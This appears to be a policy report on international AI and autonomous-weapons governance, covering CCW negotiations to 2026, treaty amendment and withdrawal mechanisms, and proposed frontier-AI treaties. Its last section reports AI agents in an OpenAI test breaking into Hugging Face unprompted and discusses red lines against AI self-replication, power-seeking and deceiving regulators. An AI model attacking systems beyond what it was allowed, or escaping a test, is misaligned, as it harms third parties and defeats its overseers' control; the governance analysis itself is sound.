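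Forty countries wanted new law by the five-yearly Review Conference in December 2021. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States offered to spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct, but few governments were interested. The conference agreed only to ten more days of meetings in 2022.

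In 2023 the members asked the experts to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could work on the rules before anyone decided whether they would be legally binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments.

The draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an approach that France and Germany, among others, had supported for some years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes prohibitions on using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict other systems by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure that somebody can switch the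 system off in time.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy up to three tanks. The December draft counts the drone as an autonomous weapon because the officer does not approve each strike, even though he set the limits. The draft would still let him use it if its effects were predictable enough. But the draft also asks states to keep a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, so a drone that could extend its mission or add lorries to its targets on its own would not comply.

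The prohibitions add less to existing law than they appear to. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a government that believes its weapons comply with it would not have to give up any of them. The detailed conditions add more, but the draft mostly uses "should" when stating them.

### Definitions, control and existing law

Governments negotiating a ban have to agree on which weapons it covers, and those with different arsenals want to cover different weapons. In 2022 China proposed a narrow category of unacceptable systems, defined by five features. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it was running, so an army could keep almost any autonomous weapon out of the category by adding an off switch.

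The experts eventually chose a much wider description, based on what a system can do. The chair, In den Bosch, said on the last day of their talks that they had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, according to a transcript published by the UN. For example, a warship may have a gun that can find and shoot down missiles automatically but that its crew normally aims by hand. A definition based on capability includes this gun, which one based on primary function might leave out. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, such as all tanks, from a particular group that personnel have picked out, such as one tank column. A missile that can choose only among the tanks in that column would apparently fall outside the description.

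The blinding laser protocol is based on intention instead of capability, since it covers only lasers designed to blind. Capability is easier to check than intention, and a rule based on it prevents a government from escaping by calling its weapon defensive. But such a rule also covers weapons that navies already use, so states may insist on weaker duties for every weapon it covers.

Human control has been just as difficult. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for "meaningful human control". American military policy has long referred instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The experts' final text of September 2026 refers to both control and human judgment, and governments immediately interpreted the words differently. Austria said humans must always remain in control. Russia agreed that control was important but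 wanted each state to decide its form. Türkiye put on record that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

Russia also argues that existing law is enough, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Some of them might, since a weapon that reliably recognises tanks could hit fewer cars than a frightened soldier does. The United States wants to spell out how existing law applies and have governments share their practices voluntarily.

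The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, thinks existing law is insufficient for autonomous weapons. Soldiers must not attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted by WGCU, doubts that machines can recognize the signs of injury or surrender as a person would. For example, an enemy with his hands half raised may be surrendering or reaching for a weapon.

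The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposed banning any autonomous weapon set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same words the landmine treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. It also proposed limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. An earlier draft had restricted the weapons to military objects, but the chair's draft of July 2026 omitted that restriction.

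### What members agreed in 2026

Support for negotiating a treaty grew quickly. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that 76 states wanted negotiations by September, including 70 CCW members.

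The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. To reach consensus, they removed references to ethics, to designing and developing the weapons, and to making the weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The ICRC had asked governments in August to keep the requirements on predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. At a meeting the week after the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

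The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so supporters of a treaty could show there how many states agreed with them. In 2025 one of its committees passed a resolution that looked ahead to "future negotiation", with 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026 the committee passed another with the support of 163 states, and the ICRC treats it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolutions are not binding, and neither opened talks in the General Assembly itself.

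CCW members met for their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

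The conference reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members wrote "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate".

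Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. The members have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but the governments that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028.

### What caused the delay?

The convention's earlier talks help to separate the possible causes, because states tried to ban the same weapons under different voting rules.

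| Talks | Subject | Could one state block? | Did major armies rely on the weapon? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, CCW (1995) | One weapon | Yes | No | Ban |
| Landmines, CCW (1996) | One weapon | Yes | Yes | Limits on use |
| Landmines, separate talks (1997) | One weapon | No | Yes | Ban, without the United States, Russia or China |
| Cluster munitions, separate talks (2008) | One weapon | No | Yes | Ban, without the United States, Russia or China |
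| Cluster munitions, CCW (2011) | One weapon | Yes | Yes | No protocol |
| Autonomous weapons, CCW (since 2014) | A broad class, with general principles agreed in 2019 | Yes | Increasingly | Non-binding text, with work continuing until 2028 |

The consensus rule did not prevent a ban on blinding lasers, but few governments wanted to keep those weapons. Changing the rule made bans on landmines and cluster munitions possible, but the largest military powers did not join them. So the rule seems to have determined whether a ban existed, but governments seem to have accepted or rejected it based on the weapon's military value.

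Consensus is hard to reach even when every government is likely to agree. If each of 128 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent, while a majority would be practically certain. Real governments don't decide independently, and small states often go along with a text they dislike, so the calculation exaggerates the danger from a random objector. But it leaves out the more serious problem that the governments with the most to lose are almost sure to object.

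Consensus also gives opponents influence over the wording. In September, Russia and the United States helped weaken the text, and in November they still opposed making it binding. The other members made concessions to reach agreement but did not get a treaty. Supporters of the consensus rule reply that a treaty needs the countries that build the weapons. South Korea wants all the major states in the process, and South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against moving them outside the convention.

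The case against starting with principles is weaker. The members talked for five years before they had any principles, so the principles cannot explain that part of the delay. India says, with some justification, that the elements agreed in 2026 build on the eleven principles and make them more concrete. By 2025, a general statement about human responsibility from 2019 had become a draft with limits on area, time and targets. The principles did lead to details, but this took more than six years and the details are still not binding.

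The general wording may have made it easier to postpone the real argument. Russia and Türkiye could accept "control" because they did not think it required them to change anything. But starting from a specific case would not necessarily have worked better. The ICRC proposed one, a ban on weapons that target people, modelled on the landmine treaty, and the experts did not include it in the draft they discussed in August. Commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, so a ban on weapons that nobody can switch off would have been easier to agree on, much as the ban on blinding lasers was, but it would have restrained hardly anyone.

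The United States seems to object more to legal duties than to human involvement. American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules in the same week that, according to Bessent, Trump accepted human involvement in military decisions as part of the unwritten Shenzhen understanding.

Supporters of a treaty could act before 2028, because Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 members, and 70 already say they want negotiations. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt the protocol the same way they adopted the original convention, which was by consensus, so opponents could claim a right to veto the finished protocol.

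The other choice is to negotiate separately, as states did on landmines, or through the General Assembly. Either route could produce a stricter text without the consent of Russia or the United States, but those countries would not have to join. Such a treaty could still stop its members from buying or hosting the weapons and make it harder for others to sell them. It would do much less to protect soldiers and civilians in a war between countries that had not joined.

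## Can a treaty be updated quickly and still hold together?

When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its landmine rules in 1996, the changes bound only the countries that accepted them. A few countries are still bound only by the 1980 version. Members of an AI treaty would probably end up under different rules more often, because AI changes faster than landmines do. They could make the treaty easier to change, but the faster methods usually take away a member's right to refuse changes or make it easier for the whole agreement to end.

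### One treaty, several versions

Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets every party take part in negotiating an amendment. Unless the treaty sets another procedure, the amendment does not bind a party that refuses it, and the old text still applies between that party and those that accepted. A country that joins later is normally bound by the new text towards the parties that accepted the amendment and by the old text towards the rest.

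Suppose 100 states belong to a treaty that requires them to report AI incidents to each other within thirty days, and 60 of them accept an amendment that shortens the deadline to three days. The new deadline applies only between states that have both accepted it, so it covers 1,770 of the 4,950 pairs of members, or about 36 per cent. In a large treaty, if a share *a* of the members accepts an amendment, it covers about *a*² of the pairs.

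Other duties can't be owed to some members and not others. A government that accepts a lower limit on training AI models can't obey it towards France and ignore it towards India, because it either trains the model or doesn't. It gives up the model, while the members that refused the amendment benefit from the extra safety without accepting the lower limit themselves. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for its rivals to accept first.

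Article 41 also lets some members change a treaty among themselves, if the treaty does not forbid it and the change doesn't affect the other members' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Two governments could probably agree to warn each other of incidents within an hour, but they could not excuse each other from a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, since that ban protects everyone. The legal commentary *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* describes the distinction between amendment and this kind of change, which lawyers call modification, as clear in theory but difficult in practice.

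### Why successful treaties stop changing

In *Treaty Stasis*, Brian Israel (2014) observed that as a successful treaty ages, new technology raises questions its drafters did not foresee, but its members become less likely to amend it. Israel was then a US State Department lawyer, writing in a personal capacity.

He gives two reasons for this "treaty stasis". First, reopening a successful treaty puts its existing benefits at risk. Some members may not ratify the new version, and others may refuse to approve a small technical change unless they can renegotiate something else. Second, a treaty with general principles lets governments deal with new activities in easier ways, such as agreements between two countries or non-binding guidelines.

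His example is the removal of dead satellites from orbit. The space treaties already settle who owns a satellite and who is liable for damage, so if one country wanted to remove another's satellite, the two could agree on the details between themselves. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty would have needed acceptance by 52 of its 103 parties at the time, and would then have applied only to those that accepted it.

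Israel concludes that a long period without new treaties may be a sign of success. His account fits satellite removal well, because each satellite has an owner who can consent to its removal. It fits mining on the moon less well, because a deal between two mining countries would not resolve a third country's claim that the minerals belong to everyone. He raises the possibility that powerful states are comfortable without new treaties because they expect their own interpretation of the existing one to prevail, but he thinks the most comfortable states are those that rely most on the treaty. In space, the powerful states are often also the ones that rely most on the treaty.

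An AI treaty might need changing before it had time to become successful in this sense. Israel also says that drafters can avoid stasis by separating the parts they expect to change and giving them an easier amendment procedure.

### What happens if governments do nothing

The available procedures differ mainly in what happens when governments fail to act. Under an ordinary amendment rule, the old duty continues, but drafters can write the treaty so that inaction brings in a new duty or ends the existing one.

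| Method and example | Who decides | Result if governments fail to act | What a dissenting state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Article 40) | Each party for itself | Old duties continue | Refuse, and keep its old duties |
| Technical annex (ship safety) | A two-thirds vote, followed by a period for objections | An adopted change takes effect | Object for itself, or gather enough objections to stop the change |
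| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | The members, by a special majority if consensus fails | An adopted change binds everyone | Vote against it, then comply or leave |
| Review conference (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | All participants, by consensus | The treaty continues unchanged | Block the final document |
| Expiry date (New START) | Both parties, if they want an extension | The duties end | Refuse to extend |
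| Withdrawal clause (most arms treaties) | The state that wants to leave | The state remains a party | Leave after giving notice |

### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, learned how slow ordinary amendments can be. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the members to accept each change before it could take effect. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments had to write a new convention to bring the changes together.

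The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. After a committee open to all members adopts an amendment, governments normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The amendment then takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. In a treaty with 150 members, the old procedure required 100 governments to accept an amendment before it could take effect, whereas under the new one it takes effect automatically unless enough members object, and 51 objections are enough to block it.

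Tacit acceptance reduces the problem of different versions, because a government that has no strong opinion or is slow to act ends up with the new duty. It doesn't remove the problem, since any government can still object and avoid the new rule. The convention's main articles still need each government's express acceptance.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. That is quick for a treaty, but better training methods could make a compute threshold badly outdated in that time. The rules for blocking amendments would also need careful design. If a treaty weighted countries' objections by computing power instead of ships, the United States might be able to block an amendment alone, because American companies own so much of the world's AI hardware.

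### The ozone adjustments

The members of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* went further than the shipping governments and gave up the right to opt out of certain changes. Article 2 lets them adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already controls. They must base any adjustment on an assessment, for which expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. Members receive a proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it.

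Members must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. For example, if 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes in total, with at least 51 from the developing countries and 26 from the rest. The original rule instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more power. A later amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced that requirement.

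Once members of the Montreal Protocol adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them six months after the UN circulates formal notice, without ratification. They adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it was due to take effect for every member eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Members have adjusted the protocol at seven of their meetings, most recently in 2018.

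A government that loses the vote has to obey or leave. It can withdraw only after four years under the protocol's first limits, and must then wait another year. The protocol forbids reservations. In practice members have reached consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has less to gain by holding out.

Governments accepted this much authority partly because it is narrow. Members can lower the limit on a listed chemical by adjustment, but adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. Members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants, through an amendment adopted in Kigali in 2016. It entered into force in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it by then.

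An AI treaty could follow the same division. Its members might allow a special majority to lower an existing compute threshold, but require ratification before the treaty regulated something new, such as the computation a model uses to answer questions. This would let members update the threshold when it became outdated, as they can expect it to, but would help much less if a new kind of AI made the threshold irrelevant.

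### Reviews that need everyone's agreement

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. They try to adopt a final document that assesses progress and sets out next steps, but it does not amend the treaty. The document needs unanimous approval, which members last achieved in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

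The May 2026 conference failed after four weeks, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators could not adopt the draft even after weakening it to seek agreement. They had removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", concerns about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals.

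Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, although they cannot ignore them. Jiji Press instead mentions differing views on nuclear disarmament. Either way, one disagreement prevented members from recording anything they agreed on. The treaty remains in force, so a failed review does less damage than a failed renewal would. But this kind of review is a poor way to keep rules up to date, because the members whose conduct most needs discussion can block the conclusions.

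### Expiry dates and the right to leave

An expiry date makes governments negotiate again and gives the dissatisfied ones some leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority could extend it. In 1995 countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for stronger reviews, a list of disarmament aims and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They have not had comparable leverage since. The 2015 review ended without agreement because of a dispute over how to carry out the Middle East resolution.

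New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows the opposite danger, that a treaty with an end date can lapse. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and neither government had to break a promise or announce its withdrawal to end it.

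A withdrawal clause instead lets one state leave while the treaty continues for the others. Arms treaties often allow this only if "extraordinary events" have endangered the state's supreme interests, but in practice the state judges that for itself. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and announced in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. Other members still disagree about whether North Korea legally left.

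A state could sometimes leave even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows this, with at least a year's notice, if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. Article 62 lets a state leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining duties. A government would have trouble arguing that rapid progress in AI was unforeseen if the parties had warned of it in the treaty's preamble.

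Drafters also have to decide whether a state may leave only part of the treaty. The default rule is that it must leave the whole treaty. A government that disliked one article of a broad AI treaty could then escape it only by giving up the incident reports and inspections it valued, which might persuade it to stay. If it left anyway, the other members would lose more than if it had withdrawn from that article alone.

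### How would a limit on AI end?

Most proposals to limit AI development assume the limits will eventually be relaxed, but pay little attention to how. Finke (2026) examines that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for a treaty that caps the computation used to train a model. The treaty's imagined members are the NATO countries and China. Some countries outside the treaty could still build fairly advanced AI, and no member has a technical means of switching off another's computers.

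Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arsenals, missile defence, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, as well as the 1922 Washington treaty on warships. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

He then judged possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria. In his order of importance, they are how accurately a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, how much freedom of decision it leaves to states, whether everyone can tell that governments have met it, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

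| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

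The most accurate condition for relaxing a limit is also hard to write down. Members might require a model that testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a safety system that was tested this way for about 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people got all ten within five days. If treaty members had accepted the private test as proof, they would have relaxed the limit too soon.

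Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree on any within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This partly reverses the order of the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members started with research and left restrictions for later. He thinks AI is developing too fast for that approach.

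A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest comparable construction so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave before the outsider catches up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke says the right notice period could change if data centres became quicker to build, or if members could reliably monitor or prevent the growth of computing power elsewhere.

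The calculation protects members against an outsider better than it protects them against each other. A member that already runs models in large data centres would not need to spend four months building. It could give notice, prepare its data and engineers, and start a much larger training run on the day its duties ended. The other members would have four months to respond, but their only effective response might be to prepare similar training runs of their own.

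The five-year term has a similar weakness, because a government can end the limit by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. Drafters could reverse the default, so that the limit stayed until members agreed to relax it. But the most cautious government could then keep it in place forever, so others might refuse to join. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen group of members could approve the move to the next stage without the rest. The ozone protocol's double majority is a tested way to choose such a group, although the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto.

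### Four conventions or one package

Making each rule easier to change does not guarantee that the rules fit together. In the law of the sea, states tried two opposite solutions to this problem.

In 1958 a UN conference in Geneva produced four conventions, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf (the seabed that extends from a coast). Governments could join whichever they liked. More than sixty joined the high seas convention, and fewer than forty joined the fishing convention. All four were in force by 1966.

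The selective membership led to a dispute in the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the continental shelf by a rule in the Convention on the Continental Shelf, which starts from a line equally distant from each coast. West Germany's coast curves inwards, so the rule would have left it with a small area. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the country was not bound by the rule. The three countries had to negotiate a different division.

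At the next major conference, from 1973 to 1982, governments put nearly every subject into one treaty and allowed almost no reservations. This let them trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. Coastal states could claim territorial waters twelve nautical miles wide and control fishing and other resources out to 200. Naval powers accepted this partly because the same treaty guaranteed their ships passage through narrow straits that the wider territorial waters would cover. If states had been able to join each part separately, a coastal state could have claimed the fishing rights without agreeing to let warships through.

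The package entered into force in November 1994, after more than twelve years. The United States and several other industrial countries objected to its rules on mining the deep seabed, which would have required companies to share technology and limit production. Almost all the first sixty ratifications came from developing countries. In July 1994 governments adopted a further agreement that removed most of the disputed mining rules, and many industrial countries then joined. Some earlier members have never accepted that agreement, so the single package now has two versions.

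The delay in bringing the Law of the Sea treaty into force was less harmful than it looks, because governments began to follow much of the treaty beforehand. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States, as provided for in the treaty, but rejected the treaty itself, which the United States still has not joined. Even when a treaty is a package that members must accept whole, a country that stays out can adopt only the parts it likes if the others let it.

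The comparison somewhat supports negotiating a package when governments have different things to trade. An AI treaty might offer countries without advanced laboratories access to AI in return for accepting inspections. That trade would be harder to enforce if the two parts were in separate treaties. But adding a subject on which a leading power refuses to compromise could delay everything else, as seabed mining did.

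### One AI institution or several?

The same choice arises for the organisations that carry out AI rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central body with several separate ones. A central body would have more political influence and avoid duplicated work. It would also help small countries, which may have only one official to send to meetings on AI. If three organisations met in different cities, one to discuss incidents, one testing and one military uses, that official would miss most of the talks.

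However, a central institution can be slow and hard to reform, and may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. Separate bodies also let a government leave one without leaving the rest. If the United States left an inspection agency, a separate incident channel could continue. But governments can exploit separate bodies by taking each dispute to the one most likely to favour them, which is called forum shopping. This is sometimes useful, because a government blocked in one organisation may be able to make progress in another.

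Cihon and his colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected AI governance to remain fragmented for some time and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies were learning to coordinate. Their caution is reasonable when nobody knows which AI problems will be most important in ten years. But fragmentation can also become permanent, because each organisation acquires staff and members who want it to continue.

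Robert Keohane and David Victor made a stronger case for separate agreements in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a set of loosely linked agreements and institutions. They argued that a well-built complex would be better than any comprehensive climate treaty that governments were likely to accept. Governments could make different commitments on different subjects and change one without reopening the rest. Among other conditions, the agreements should be compatible and somebody should be accountable for them. Keohane and Victor were not optimistic that the existing complex would cut emissions fast enough.

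HFCs are a good test of their argument. Companies adopted these refrigerants to replace chemicals that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out, because HFCs do not destroy ozone. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol included them among the gases that developed countries had to limit. The Montreal Protocol was therefore encouraging the use of chemicals that the Kyoto Protocol was meant to reduce.

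The ozone treaty's members eventually used the Kigali amendment to resolve the conflict, relying on expert panels and a fund they already had. Governments didn't need to merge the two systems, which supports Keohane and Victor. But the amendment came nineteen years after Kyoto, and by then companies had installed HFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners around the world. If one AI agreement required laboratories to publish their safety tests and another forbade them to reveal methods of attack, the laboratories would need the conflict resolved before their next release.

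## How would the proposed AI treaties handle the same incident?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, although OpenAI had not told them to attack it. No AI treaty was in force, so no government had a treaty duty to prevent or report the break-in. Researchers and campaigners had already proposed several kinds of agreement that might have applied. The strictest proposal could have stopped OpenAI from training such a capable model, but it has no rule about AI systems that break into other people's computers.

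### What each proposal settles in advance

More than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced limits that AI must not cross. The Call is an appeal, not a draft treaty, and it names dangers such as engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation but leaves governments to choose the red lines, write them and decide who enforces them. As of December 2026, governments have not done so.

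Some scientists had already written a list. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI, and agreed on five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
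- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention with protocols. States that sign the convention would agree on an objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity), a set of principles and a conference of the parties. The paper suggests nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's economic gains to military uses. It recommends starting with one on public safety, which could sort AI systems into four tiers.

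| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restriction |
| Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safety measures lower the risk |

The safety protocol would also create the bodies that apply these tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor states, and a way to settle disputes.

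Villalobos and Maas fear that a convention with only general duties would be ineffective, as many framework conventions have been. They prefer a hybrid treaty, with detailed duties wherever states already agree. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, it would also include a timetable for future protocols and an institution to verify compliance from the start.

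Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty under which companies could develop powerful models only while the risk remained acceptable. On signing, members would agree to audit every model above a compute threshold, as well as the security and management of the company developing it, and to pause development if the risk became unacceptable. The treaty would leave AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to set and revise the threshold. That leaves a lot open, since the proposals their paper reviews put the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

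The most detailed of these proposals is a draft agreement of fifteen articles by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. The draft bans the development of superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it. It also fixes several numbers:

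- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

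The draft leaves some details to later annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring factories. A technical body would keep a list of approved training methods and could change the numbers. The United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, could each veto its decisions.

### Did the agents cross a line?

The scientists' red line on cyberattacks depends on what a system can do. Even if the break-in at Hugging Face caused little damage, it could show that the agents were able to cause serious losses elsewhere, which would mean OpenAI's system had crossed the line. This wording would be awkward for companies that test for hacking skills, because a high score might be evidence of a violation. Governments could instead prohibit only actual attacks, but they would then have to specify how much harm an attack must do to count.

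Under the framework convention alone, other governments could complain that the agents were not "safe", but they would have no specific rule to cite. The safety protocol would add a rule forbidding states to allow a system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety. Breaking into one company's computers is not a global catastrophe, but it could change assessors' view of how dangerous the system is.

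Suppose that assessors see a 1 per cent chance that a model is of a dangerous type, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. Otherwise, they think it is harmless. They would put the yearly risk at one in 100,000. The model then breaks out of a test, which they think a dangerous model would do half of the time and a harmless one 2 per cent of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

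(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

The yearly risk is now about one in 5,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments could look to other industries when choosing their limits, and mention that nuclear regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000. If governments chose the same limit for AI, this model would have been acceptable before the break-in and unacceptable afterwards. But the assessors' numbers are all invented, and in a real case American and Chinese assessors could easily disagree on the numbers.

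The conditional treaty does not ban break-ins either. Its security audits would be of limited help, because they are mainly meant to stop thieves from getting into a company's systems and stealing a model, whereas at OpenAI the agents got out. An audit of the company's emergency procedures might have been more useful.

The superintelligence agreement would have made it illegal for OpenAI to train the model with more than 10^24 FLOP after the agreement took effect, regardless of what the agents did later. If OpenAI had trained the model earlier, it could have kept running it in a monitored facility. The test would then probably have been legal too, because testing a model usually means running it, not training it. No article in the agreement deals with an AI system that breaks into someone else's computers.

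The hybrid treaty would cover the break-in only if states had already agreed on a detailed rule for such events. A hybrid signed in 2024 might have had a detailed article on nuclear launch and nothing on incidents. Negotiators starting in December 2026 could draw on more, including the incident channel and the leaders' call for governments to share incident reports. They should not copy the Council of Europe convention's exception for activities before a system's release. Villalobos and Maas count it among the convention's significant gaps, and it might exclude this break-in because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

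### Would anyone have had to report it?

Scholefield and colleagues want governments to require companies, and allow citizens, to report harm caused by AI. They expect that the public and policymakers may act only after seeing real damage, so reports could build support for a treaty. But they recommend incident reporting as preparation for their treaty, and the treaty itself would not require it. A cloud company would have to report how much computation OpenAI had bought, but not what OpenAI's agents had done with it.

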